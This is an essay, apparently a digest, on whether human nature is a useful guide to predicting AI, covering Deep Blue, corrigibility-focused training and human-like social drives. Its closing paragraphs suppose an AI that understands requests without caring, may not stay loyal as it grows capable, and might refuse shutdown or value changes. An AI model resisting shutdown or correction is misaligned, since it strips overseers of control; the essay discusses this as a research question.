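Yudkowsky and Soares warn against predicting AI from human nature at all. One mistake they describe is thinking that a mind must be human-like because it works, and the opposite mistake is thinking that it can't work because it isn't human-like. In 1989 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov called the idea of a computer becoming champion ridiculous. Seven years later IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". The computer found the move by searching an enormous number of positions. A person with no desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue had no such desire and still beat Kasparov in a match the following year.

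They also expect a sufficiently capable AI to know exactly what people mean by a request, but fear that it won't care. If they are right, perfect communication wouldn't be enough to make a machine safe to use.

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* tentatively defends comparing AI to people as a way to anticipate its dangers. People pursue goals, deceive each other, notice what situation they are in and can be dangerous in proportion to their abilities, so anyone who imagines AI as a new group of people will expect some of the right dangers. The essay adds that AI lacks the instincts that make most people fairly kind, so nobody should assume a polite AI is as harmless as a polite person. It even expresses hope that developers will soon build more human-like agents, so that their odd behaviour alarms the public before they become seriously dangerous. One commenter doubts that this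 would work, because some people are already falling in love with their chatbots.

Any machine that can do nearly everything a competent person can do also poses a dilemma. Either it works internally much as people do, or it doesn't.

If the machine wants what people want, people can understand it fairly well, but it may become much more powerful very quickly. Its owners could make ten thousand copies of its best ideas and habits of thought, or give it room to think about far more at once. It could also learn from projects that take longer than a human lifetime. It would still think like a person, but nobody has experience with a person like that.

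If a machine doesn't want what people want, people can't understand it by imagining themselves in its place, as they do with each other. A goal or an idea in such a mind might be connected to the rest of it in ways that have no human equivalent. People could still look for patterns in what the machine does, but these could stop holding as soon as its abilities or circumstances changed.

A machine can resemble people in some respects and not others, so the dilemma is less strict than it sounds. Language models represent many human concepts, but at least one model adds numbers in a way no person does. A machine that thinks unlike people can also do less damage in some kinds of work, such as writing formal proofs, because a computer can check the results. But nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a machine will remain loyal after it becomes more capable.

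Researchers are trying to build AI both with and without human-like motives. Max Harms, whom Robert Wiblin interviewed, wants to train AI with the single objective of deferring to human control. It would have no moral values of its own, and developers would reward it for being willing to give up power or shut itself down. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* looks for ways to give AI something like the drives that sometimes make people care about each other, though it says nobody yet knows how to write the code.

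Harms's machine would have motives very unlike a person's, and would be only as good as whoever controlled it. A machine with human social drives might refuse to help a tyrant. But people generally don't let others kill them or rewrite their values, so it might also refuse to be switched off.
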